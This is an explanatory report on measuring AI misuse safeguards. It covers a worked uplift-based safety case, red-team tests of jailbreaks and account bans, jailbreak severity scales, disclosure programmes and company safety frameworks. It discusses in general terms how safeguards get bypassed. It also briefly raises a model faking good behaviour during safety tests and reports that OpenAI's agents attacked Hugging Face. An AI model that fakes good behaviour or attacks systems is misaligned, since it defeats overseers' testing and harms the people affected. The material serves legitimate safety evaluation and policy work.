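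Moving between hosted models carries some risk for the attacker. Every refused attempt leaves a record with another company, and the companies can share information, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the producer of Kenyan political posts. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any of them.

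## The UK AI Security Institute's example safety case

FAR.AI's ranking measures how much it costs to break a model's safeguards. It doesn't measure how many people would try, how much the model would help them or how much damage they would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could combine all four into one estimate of expected harm. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere. The developer and its figures are hypothetical, but the method shows what a company would have to establish before calling the remaining risk acceptable.

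### Where safety cases come from

The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* follows the Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Britain first formally introduced safety cases in 1965, for its nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The offshore energy, aviation, rail and car industries adopted them later. In industries like these, the company has to show that it keeps risk below an acceptable level, and *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes the same burden of proof for advanced AI.

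*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. For instance, a model's poor score on a hacking test supports the claim that the model can't help hackers, but only if the test resembles real hacking. A safety case states that assumption as a separate claim, so critics can challenge it directly.

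The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* applies this thinking to misuse in five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which actors they must stop, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The Institute recommends that outsiders gather or assess some of the evidence and review the final justification. The fifth step is the hardest, because the developer needs to know what test result corresponds to an acceptable risk. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as one way to find out.

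### The claim and the attacker

The top claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from a class of misuse above a threshold, which the developer might set in deaths or dollars per year. The developer already knows that the model would give meaningful help without safeguards.

The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means that this person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way, which Clymer and colleagues call a pathway. The case rests on these claims:

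| Claim | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The model raises the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along this pathway | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
| The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | The company's policies |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert assessment |
| The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the deployed ones | They differ only in how often the developer patches them |
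| Testers are more competent than novices and well motivated | Technical credentials, large payments, no shares in the company |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that it is unlikely to fake good behaviour |
| The estimate accounts for the time attackers lose to bans | A separate test, with expert adjustments |
| The risk calculation is cautious | Expert assessment |
| The forecast covers a sudden failure of all safeguards | A simulation, with expert assessment of its assumptions |
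| The safeguards stay in place | The company's policies, and no outsider likely to remove them |

If all of these hold and the forecast for the next month is below the threshold, the top claim follows. The first claim has to rule out every attacker and pathway that the rest of the case ignores. The weapons team in Yemen and the state-backed hackers that Anthropic caught would not count as lone novices, so a developer worried about them would need further safety cases.

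### Measuring the effort of evasion

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the pathway, and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards. Red teamers then try to get the answers, in any order and with any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). Each red teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled over time. The curve is more informative than a success rate because it distinguishes an attacker who has to work for every answer from one who spends three weeks finding a jailbreak and then uses it to get all of them.

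This test runs most of the safeguards together: trained refusals, an input classifier and an exchange classifier. If two layers miss the same attacks, the curves reflect that overlap, which the separate scores OpenAI published could not show.

Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their score for each ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. In an invented example, a tester who spends 20 hours on jailbreaks and triggers three bans, each adding 10 hours, gets a score of 50 hours. Experts adjust the added time to account for illegal methods that testers can't use.

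The test also has to account for patching, because the hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester with a universal jailbreak could work through the entire set of requests in an afternoon, before any patch, while a real attacker might be able to use only a few answers a day. The test therefore triggers patching after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. The limit of three is an expert judgement about how many answers a novice could use in a day. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer can make variations of one and give them to several testers to better estimate how well patching works.

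### Turning delay into expected harm

The uplift model converts these curves into risk. Its inputs are of very different quality:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts | Experts' judgement |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts' judgement |
| f(t) | How long attackers are willing to keep trying | Experts' judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without this assistant | Experts' judgement |
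| p_pre(t) | Chance of success with the unprotected assistant | Judgement informed by capability tests |
| Q | Requests per unit of time with the unprotected assistant | Judgement informed by capability tests |
| E(r) | Extra time needed to evade safeguards for r requests | Red teaming, with adjustments and extrapolation |

The risk with and without the protected assistant is

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt,

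R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt,

and the uplift is U = R_post − R_none. Each integral averages the chance of success over the different lengths of time that attackers persist. (The paper's printed formula for R_none contains p_pre, apparently by mistake, since that would make the uplift zero or negative.)

The red-team results enter through p_post, the chance of success with the protected assistant:

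p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and makes three requests a day. With an unprotected model, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the attacker's chance of success on day 60 is the same as it would have been on day 20 without them. If four out of five attackers give up before day 60, only one in five gets that far.

Taken literally, the formula can overstate how well safeguards work. If evading them took years, it would put the attacker's chance of success near zero, even though the same person could abandon the assistant and work from textbooks. A developer should therefore treat p_none as a floor on that chance.

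Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them cautious. One is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But an assistant might also encourage attempts by people who would never have started, which would raise *a*.

### A worked example

The following simplified example, with invented numbers, ignores time and counts only whether people give up on the model. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt an attack. Without the model 0.01% succeed, and with an unprotected model 0.1% do. People who give up on the model carry on without it. If 90% give up,

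900 × 0.0001 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 successes a year.

| Situation | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---:|---:|
| No model | 0.10 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Safeguards make 50% give up on the model | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Safeguards make 90% give up on the model | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the uplift by the damage per success gives the expected extra harm.

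Now suppose that someone publishes a bypass that anyone can reuse. Nobody has to give up any more, and the rate rises from 0.19 to 1.0 successes a year for as long as the bypass works. If the threshold is 0.2 extra successes a year, the 90% safeguards pass comfortably with 0.09. A public bypass that stays open for m months raises the year's uplift to

0.09 + 0.81 × m/12,

which crosses the threshold after about seven weeks.

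The 90% figure can't show how likely this is. Perhaps all attackers face the same difficult obstacle and a tenth have the patience to overcome it. Or perhaps a tenth already have a reliable bypass, which one forum post could give to the rest. A public bypass could also attract new attackers. If it doubled the number of attackers, the rate would be 2.0 successes a year.

The baseline also matters, because attackers can use other models. If a weaker model already gave everyone a 0.05% chance of success, the baseline would be 0.5 successes a year. Safeguards that made 90% of attackers give up on the new model would leave a total of 0.55, so its uplift would be only 0.05. The new release would look safer than the one in the table, even though attackers would succeed almost three times as often as they do there. Uplift is the right measure of what a release adds, but a small uplift doesn't show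 that the total risk is low.

### Monitoring after release

A developer that follows the example safety case keeps testing after release. Its red team can work for months, search social media, and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as attackers might. If the tests show risk rising towards the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case. Attempts begin at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak removes all protection. Each attacker then continues from their existing progress, but at the speed of someone with an unprotected model. With the example's parameters, risk does not cross the threshold until three months after the jailbreak appears, because attempts take a long time to complete.

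The developer has at most two months to notice that risk is rising, because the three months begin when the jailbreak appears and the one-month limit begins only when the developer notices. That should be enough time for a jailbreak posted on a popular forum, but perhaps not for one that a small group keeps to itself. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try to misuse the model, although a widely publicised one probably would.

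Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the example safety case is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. The example therefore suits biological weapons projects better than many cyberattacks.

The last claim in the table is that safeguards stay in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where they did not. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. They were contractors rather than anonymous members of the public, which presumably lowered the risk, but the gap lasted eleven times as long as the one month the example allows. The paper's evidence for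 the claim would not have prevented the gap, because it covers outsiders who might remove the safeguards and relies on company policy for everything else. A developer would need evidence that the classifiers run on every route to the model, such as results from regular test requests sent through each one.

### How far to trust the number

Only E(r) comes directly from testing the safeguards, and the other inputs can easily matter more. In the worked example, improving the safeguards so that 90% of people give up instead of 50% cuts uplift by a factor of five. But if experts can say only that between 100 and 10,000 people will try, the uplift with the better safeguards could be from 0.009 to 0.9. Companies can't count attackers from their own records, because those records include only the attackers they caught.

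Surveys can make such judgements more systematic. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines historical cases with a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. When respondents were asked to suppose that frontier AI had made elite hacking ability widely available to moderately skilled people, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median expected annual damage from worms rose two- to fivefold. These are still opinions about a hypothetical, but a developer can put such a range into an uplift model and see whether its decision changes.

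Even E(r) depends on whether paid testers resemble attackers. The safety case requires testers who are individually better than novices, and most professional red teamers surely are. But novices can use whatever the best attackers publish. When Anthropic tested its classifier cascade, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty did. The relevant comparison is therefore between the whole red team and whoever first finds and shares a bypass. The AI Security Institute says of all safety cases that a search that finds no problems counts as evidence only when there are good reasons to trust the search.

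Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers should put numbers on such risks at all. Their template uses a qualitative threshold because they think nobody can yet evaluate quantitative ones reliably, and that linking test results to a numerical threshold would suggest more rigour than the methods have. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that such a model is generally more helpful than none. Developers can compensate for the uncertainty by choosing pessimistic inputs, though Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies unnecessarily.

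Both sides have a point, and the right answer depends on how close the estimated uplift is to the threshold. The calculation gives a good reason to release if uplift stays far below the threshold for every plausible number of attackers, but if it stays below only with the middle estimate, the developer is relying on a guess. The calculation also helps identify which guesses matter. In the worked example, spending another month measuring the give-up rate more precisely would make little sense while the number of attackers remained uncertain by a factor of 100.

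### The objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older field of safety assurance, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. They mainly criticize earlier work, including a 2024 framework that Clymer co-wrote, but much of their criticism also applies to the misuse example.

Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. Engineers build a case throughout a system's life, from the first design to retirement. Aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions made throughout their development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A misuse safety case built this way would include decisions about what a model learns.

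Clymer and colleagues' example covers the later part of the model's life well, since testing continues for as long as the model is in use. The criticism is fair for the earlier part. An appendix to their paper describes removing dangerous material from training data, but their safety case starts with a finished, dangerous model. They reply, in effect, that removal may not work well because dangerous knowledge often has legitimate uses too. A full safety case would explain what the developer tried before the model was finished and why the model still needed so much protection around it.

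Feakins and colleagues also criticise Goemans and colleagues for supporting a claim with evidence but no argument that connects the two. The misuse example has the same weakness wherever the only evidence is "expert assessment". If experts say that a set of requests represents what attackers would ask, a reviewer needs to know which attacks they considered and where they disagreed. Without those details, the reviewer can see where the safety case relies on expert judgement but can't check that judgement.

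A third difference is the standard for what counts as safe enough. British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that a company must keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. If the only test is a threshold, a developer just below it has no further duty. In the worked example, a company with an uplift of 0.19 and a limit of 0.2 could decline an easy improvement that would halve the risk. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to respond quickly even when risk is already below the threshold, particularly when that is easy, but their safety case doesn't require it. Adding the requirement would clearly improve the safety case and make its result less sensitive to the exact threshold.

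Safety engineers have long worried about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues connect this to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a product is safe may well stop looking for reasons it isn't. The most promising remedy is to have people who gain nothing from the release look for those reasons. The example does this for its red teamers, who are paid for success and can't own shares, but not for the experts who judge most of the other inputs.

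### When the model cannot do the harm

Before safeguards mattered so much, developers mostly relied on a simpler safety case called an inability argument, which claims that the model couldn't give meaningful help even without safeguards. In the uplift model, this means that p_pre is about the same as p_none. The uplift is then close to zero however many attackers there are, even if they jailbreak the model.

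Goemans and colleagues set out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer first identifies the easiest ways a model could add to the risk, such as helping a technical non-expert find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. It then chooses proxy tasks, such as hacking competitions, to test whether the model helps that much. If the model can't help with the easiest cases, it probably can't help with harder ones. Entirely new kinds of attack are harder to anticipate, so the developer also has to monitor for them after release.

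As models improve, the inability argument becomes hard to prove before it becomes false, because test results near the limit leave doubt about whether better prompting or tools would have pushed the model over it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company must strengthen its safeguards both when a model reaches a capability threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one. Eventually a model does too well on a test to support an inability argument for that task, as Claude Mythos 5 did on the Firefox test.

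The safeguards case also relies on inability arguments. One is the claim that the model adds to risk through only one pathway, which implies that it can't do so through any other. Clymer and colleagues also argue that the model behaves the same in tests and in use, partly because it can't cause large-scale harm on its own or fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Both premises were reasonable in May 2025, but a developer using the template now would need new evidence for them. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face, though that attack was far smaller than the disasters Clymer and colleagues had in mind.

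### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has come fairly close to publishing a misuse safety case for a real model. In May 2025 it released a report arguing that its safeguards met its own standard for models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard requires protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" the model and sets seven criteria. Anthropic acknowledges that people could reasonably interpret the standard in different ways, and that a precise or quantitative target for robustness is hard to identify. One reason it gives is that nobody has yet established empirically whether AI can help individuals obtain and use such weapons. This is much the same problem as estimating p_pre and p_none, and Anthropic responded by arguing in words instead of calculating an expected harm.

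Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required Risk Reports. Anthropic says these explain how a model's capabilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, and assess the overall level of risk. One report examines how available highly effective universal jailbreaks are and how the company fixes them. The worked example lacked this evidence most, and it matters because a jailbreak shared among attackers can defeat safeguards that perform well on average.

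According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 report considers both the absolute risk and the extra risk given everyone else's models. It also disclosed the eleven-month gap in the classifiers, which was candid of the company. But the report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, although Anthropic had by then released Fable 5. Thezvi criticises this omission and adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, had the power to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

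## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Developers can't expect to remove every jailbreak. A classifier learns the boundary between harmful and harmless requests from a limited set of examples. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that no model learns such a boundary perfectly, so an attacker can always find a way across it. Good defences only make the search harder. Whoever receives a report of a new jailbreak therefore has to decide how serious it is and how to respond, with options ranging from a routine patch to shutting off public access to the model.

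In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to make that decision, and they ended up in the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic published a draft severity scale in July, and an industry body followed with its own version in November.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic's proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

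- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit kits. The top score of 4 goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score drops if most of the output is useless and it takes an expert to pick out the rest.
- Breadth is how many kinds of target or task the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
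- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks. SecurityBrief UK describes a middle step for techniques that ordinary red teaming would find. A score of 0 is for those that take months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

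Adding scores makes sense if the scale is exponential, because adding points then multiplies the danger. If each extra point roughly doubled the danger, for instance, three extra points would multiply it by about eight, whichever axes they came from.

When axis scores are added rather than multiplied, a jailbreak can get a high total even if one of its scores is zero. For example, a jailbreak that anyone can look up, that needs no skill and that works on every task would get top marks on three axes, even if it gave an attacker nothing beyond what a free scanner provides. Anthropic avoids this by stopping the scoring when capability gain is zero and rating the jailbreak CJS-0.

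Adding the scores can also understate a danger. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis. The first might reveal an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use, while the second might save a beginner a few hours of work. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise the level above the calculated one. It suggests doing so when a single output is dangerous enough on its own, when no fix will be available soon, or when combining the jailbreak with other unfixed ones makes it worse.

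Assessors may never lower the level below the calculated one. This rule is sensible, because a company under pressure could otherwise always find some mitigating circumstance. But it applies only to the total, so a company that wants a low rating can still give a low score for capability gain, the axis that depends most on judgement.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time to find the flaw, and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have given attackers something new and deserved a rating above CJS-0. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output has zero capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

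Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's CJS scale as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Unlike a CVSS base score, a CJS rating means little without a date, because it describes what a jailbreak adds to the tools available at the time. Log4Shell's CVSS base score was 10 in 2021 and is still 10, because it describes the flaw itself, and an unpatched server is as exposed now as it was then.

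An earlier jailbreak score, also inspired by CVSS, has no such baseline. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines the share of vendors affected (V), the share of models affected (M), the share of subjects to which a user can adapt the technique (R) and the average fidelity of the output (F):

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F).

0DIN's example jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity, which gives it a score of 6.95. A jailbreak that worked everywhere would score 10 even if its answers could be found in any textbook. 0DIN does count how many companies a jailbreak affects, which Anthropic's four axes don't cover. This count matters for repair because if a jailbreak works on five companies' models, all five have to fix it.

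The Log4Shell example also shows how scoring only what a researcher demonstrates can understate a jailbreak's severity. A careful researcher may choose an old, harmless target, and the jailbreak would then be rated CJS-0 even though the same technique might find unknown flaws. As with Amazon's finding, assessors would need to try the technique on harder tasks. CNAS similarly recommends that government testers reproduce each reported attack and its variants and try them on other companies' models.

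### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In November 2026 it released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it has four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

| Component | Category | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
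|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | No improvement on existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | Needs a highly skilled person to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
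| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Needs very costly computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The two categories combine into a final rating from low to critical. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework should help organisations decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

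Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. The most important change is that capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. A jailbreak that adds little capability can't get a high rating just because it is public and easy to use, and presumably one that adds a lot can't get a low rating just because it is hard to find. This rule would separate the two jailbreaks with equal totals in the earlier example, whereas Anthropic's draft relies on someone deciding to raise the first one's rating.

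The Forum also defines the top score for capability gain differently from Anthropic, whose 4 depends on how much the output would help an expert. The Forum's 3 depends on how much of the model's ability the jailbreak unlocks. This is easier to measure because a developer can run the same tests on the jailbroken model and on a version without safeguards. But if a model is only slightly better than the free alternatives, a complete bypass would fit the description of a 3 even though attackers would gain very little. The final version should specify which comparison takes priority.

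A jailbreak that scores zero in the Forum's framework can still be harmful, but the company should handle it through its usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings. For example, black-market services already sell attacks that flood a website with traffic, so a jailbreak that gets a model to launch one adds little to what attackers can already do. It would score higher if the model's attack were better than the ones for sale.

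### A baseline that moves

Both schemes measure capability gain against what attackers could otherwise use, a baseline that keeps improving. The argument for this is that fixing a jailbreak prevents only the harm the jailbreak adds. The moving baseline also fits Anthropic's policy of letting defenders use Fable 5 to find whatever other models can find.

The drawback, as with uplift in a safety case, is that total risk can rise a lot without anyone recording a serious jailbreak. Suppose free tools give an amateur a 10% chance of breaking into a certain kind of network, and a jailbreak of a new model raises this to 12%. Assessors reasonably call that a small gain. A year later, free tools also give a 12% chance, and a jailbreak of the next model raises it to 14%. After five such rounds the chance has doubled to 20%, but every jailbreak was rated low because fixing it would have reduced the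 risk only slightly at the time.

Counting jailbroken models towards the baseline would create a more serious problem. Anthropic's list of what attackers already have includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could cover a rival's poorly protected model. If two companies' models have jailbreaks that give the same help, each company can rate its own jailbreak as adding nothing because the other exists. Neither company then has a reason to fix its jailbreak, although fixing both would remove the help entirely. Assessors could avoid this by excluding from the baseline any help that depends on an unfixed jailbreak.

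The benefit to defenders is a much stronger reason to use a moving baseline for finding vulnerabilities than for other tasks. Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to block all help with ransomware, but a jailbreak that produced ransomware no better than what criminals already have would be rated CJS-0. Anthropic would presumably fix it anyway, but not because of the rating.

### What the ratings leave out

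Both schemes cover only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want developers to produce similar ones for other catastrophic risks. Relabelling the scale would not be enough for biology. Assessors can run existing scanners to check whether they find a software flaw, but nobody can safely test whether a novice could finish a biological weapon using public information. Breadth would probably also matter more, because weapons projects have many steps, and Anthropic notes that where harm depends on several steps, a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. The Forum could draw on existing work, since Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists briefs on biosafety thresholds and on ways to reduce biological misuse.

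Neither scheme considers whether the company would notice someone using the jailbreak. A technique that gets an account banned after ten requests could score the same on all four axes as one that goes undetected for months. This is a major omission for a company that relies on monitoring as heavily as OpenAI does.

A jailbreak's consequences also depend on what the model can access. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its effects, such as unauthorised access to data, and not just by the technique. The same jailbreak does more damage in an agent connected to a company's files than in a simple chatbot. CNAS partly accounts for this with its depth axis, which separates jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that last through a long autonomous task. Its other axes are universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely the technique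 could spread.

Even perfect ratings of individual jailbreaks would not measure how good the safeguards are overall. A company that pays well for reports will learn of more jailbreaks than one that discourages them, so a long list may reflect a thorough search. The list also omits jailbreaks that nobody has found or reported. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak. This is closer to a measure of the whole system, though it has the weaknesses of any static test. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by letting assessors raise a rating when several open jailbreaks combine, but this covers only known jailbreaks.

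### Who assigns the rating

Developers currently grade jailbreak reports about their own products, often with rubrics that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages developers to understate severity, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of these developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that companies still dispute how severe its findings are and decide by themselves when to update their safeguards.

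A published scale helps, because an outside expert can check a company's scores against it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company's leadership would have to approve any decision to override the expert, and overrides would appear in published statistics. Such appeals would address the main weakness of Anthropic's raise-only rule, which is that the company still chooses the score for capability gain.

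Developers can only rate the jailbreaks they know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies ran bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed. It was also unclear whether participants could warn another company that the same jailbreak worked on its model.

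Publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help attackers. That justifies a delay, but not a permanent ban on discussing the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep prompts and harmful answers secret but be allowed to describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

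Anthropic already does much of this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one through HackerOne, a platform for security reports, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other vendors, and may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, and it has warned that without well-paid, legitimate channels, a researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

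Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says it prefers the feedback tools inside its products because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried Google's tools and found a way to flag a single answer but none to describe a technique. On this evidence the critics are right, because even if a repair takes months, the company can start sooner if it knows about the problem.

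In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them on a common scale, notify every affected company at once and publish how long repairs take. CNAS would give a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. Government testers could share findings quickly with other agencies. But in June the government was a party to the dispute over how serious a jailbreak was, so a company might not accept its grade as neutral. An independent body would avoid that conflict, although developers would fund the bounties paid by the proposed one.

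Software security has had a comparable body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. It passes reports to affected vendors and publishes advisories once the vendors have fixes. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process. AI companies don't have to take part.

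## What company frameworks and EU rules ask for as proof

A severity rating helps a company decide how quickly to fix one jailbreak. A document called a frontier safety framework sets out how the company decides whether its safeguards as a whole are good enough for it to release a model. Twelve developers published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

In most frameworks, the company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a known biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model reaches this capability threshold, the company has to add safeguards, and someone has to decide that they suffice.

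Most companies use capability thresholds to decide when they need safeguards, as a compromise between two other possible triggers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that the computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, while risk is the most direct measure but very hard to estimate. A capability threshold doesn't determine how good the safeguards have to be.

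### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

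To show that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, OpenAI can rely on any of three claims, or a combination:

| Claim | Examples of evidence OpenAI might use |
|---|---|
| Users can't get dangerous help from the model | Red teamers' success for the resources they spend, jailbreaks found in real use, bounties, benchmarks |
| OpenAI catches misusers before they do unacceptable harm | Precision and recall under red teaming, response times, time to fix a jailbreak, how many accounts a tester can open undetected |
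| The people with access will not misuse the model | Gradual release to wider groups, with monitoring for abuse |

This list is sensible and covers much more than a benchmark score. OpenAI also dropped its earlier method, now calling it flawed, of rerunning capability tests on the protected model. Such a rerun mostly shows that the model refuses plainly worded questions. The company says it sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't state these thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what result would count as a failure.

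OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can decide without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI has outsiders test its safeguards only if it thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available. The four assessors embedded at OpenAI are starting with training and internal use, but their terms would also suit misuse safeguards. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings.

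If the safeguards fall short, the advisory group can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or a more limited release. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the 2025 version specifies none. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity and described the safeguards this required, so it was still working out its standard for the most dangerous models when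 it already had one to release.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition prevents a race to the bottom between two companies with the same rule, because they can't both have the stronger safeguards. It helps much less if a third company has very weak safeguards. Both companies could then weaken theirs considerably and still have stronger safeguards than the third, and each could argue that overall risk had barely changed because attackers could already use the third company's model.

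### Anthropic's test

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a fairly specific standard for models that might help with weapons of mass destruction. Attackers with realistic access and resources had to be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. It specified an attacker, a baseline and a type of failure, but included no numbers.

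Version 3 of the policy puts more weight on Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) says "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The evidence is therefore an overall risk assessment instead of a pass on a fixed safeguard standard. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

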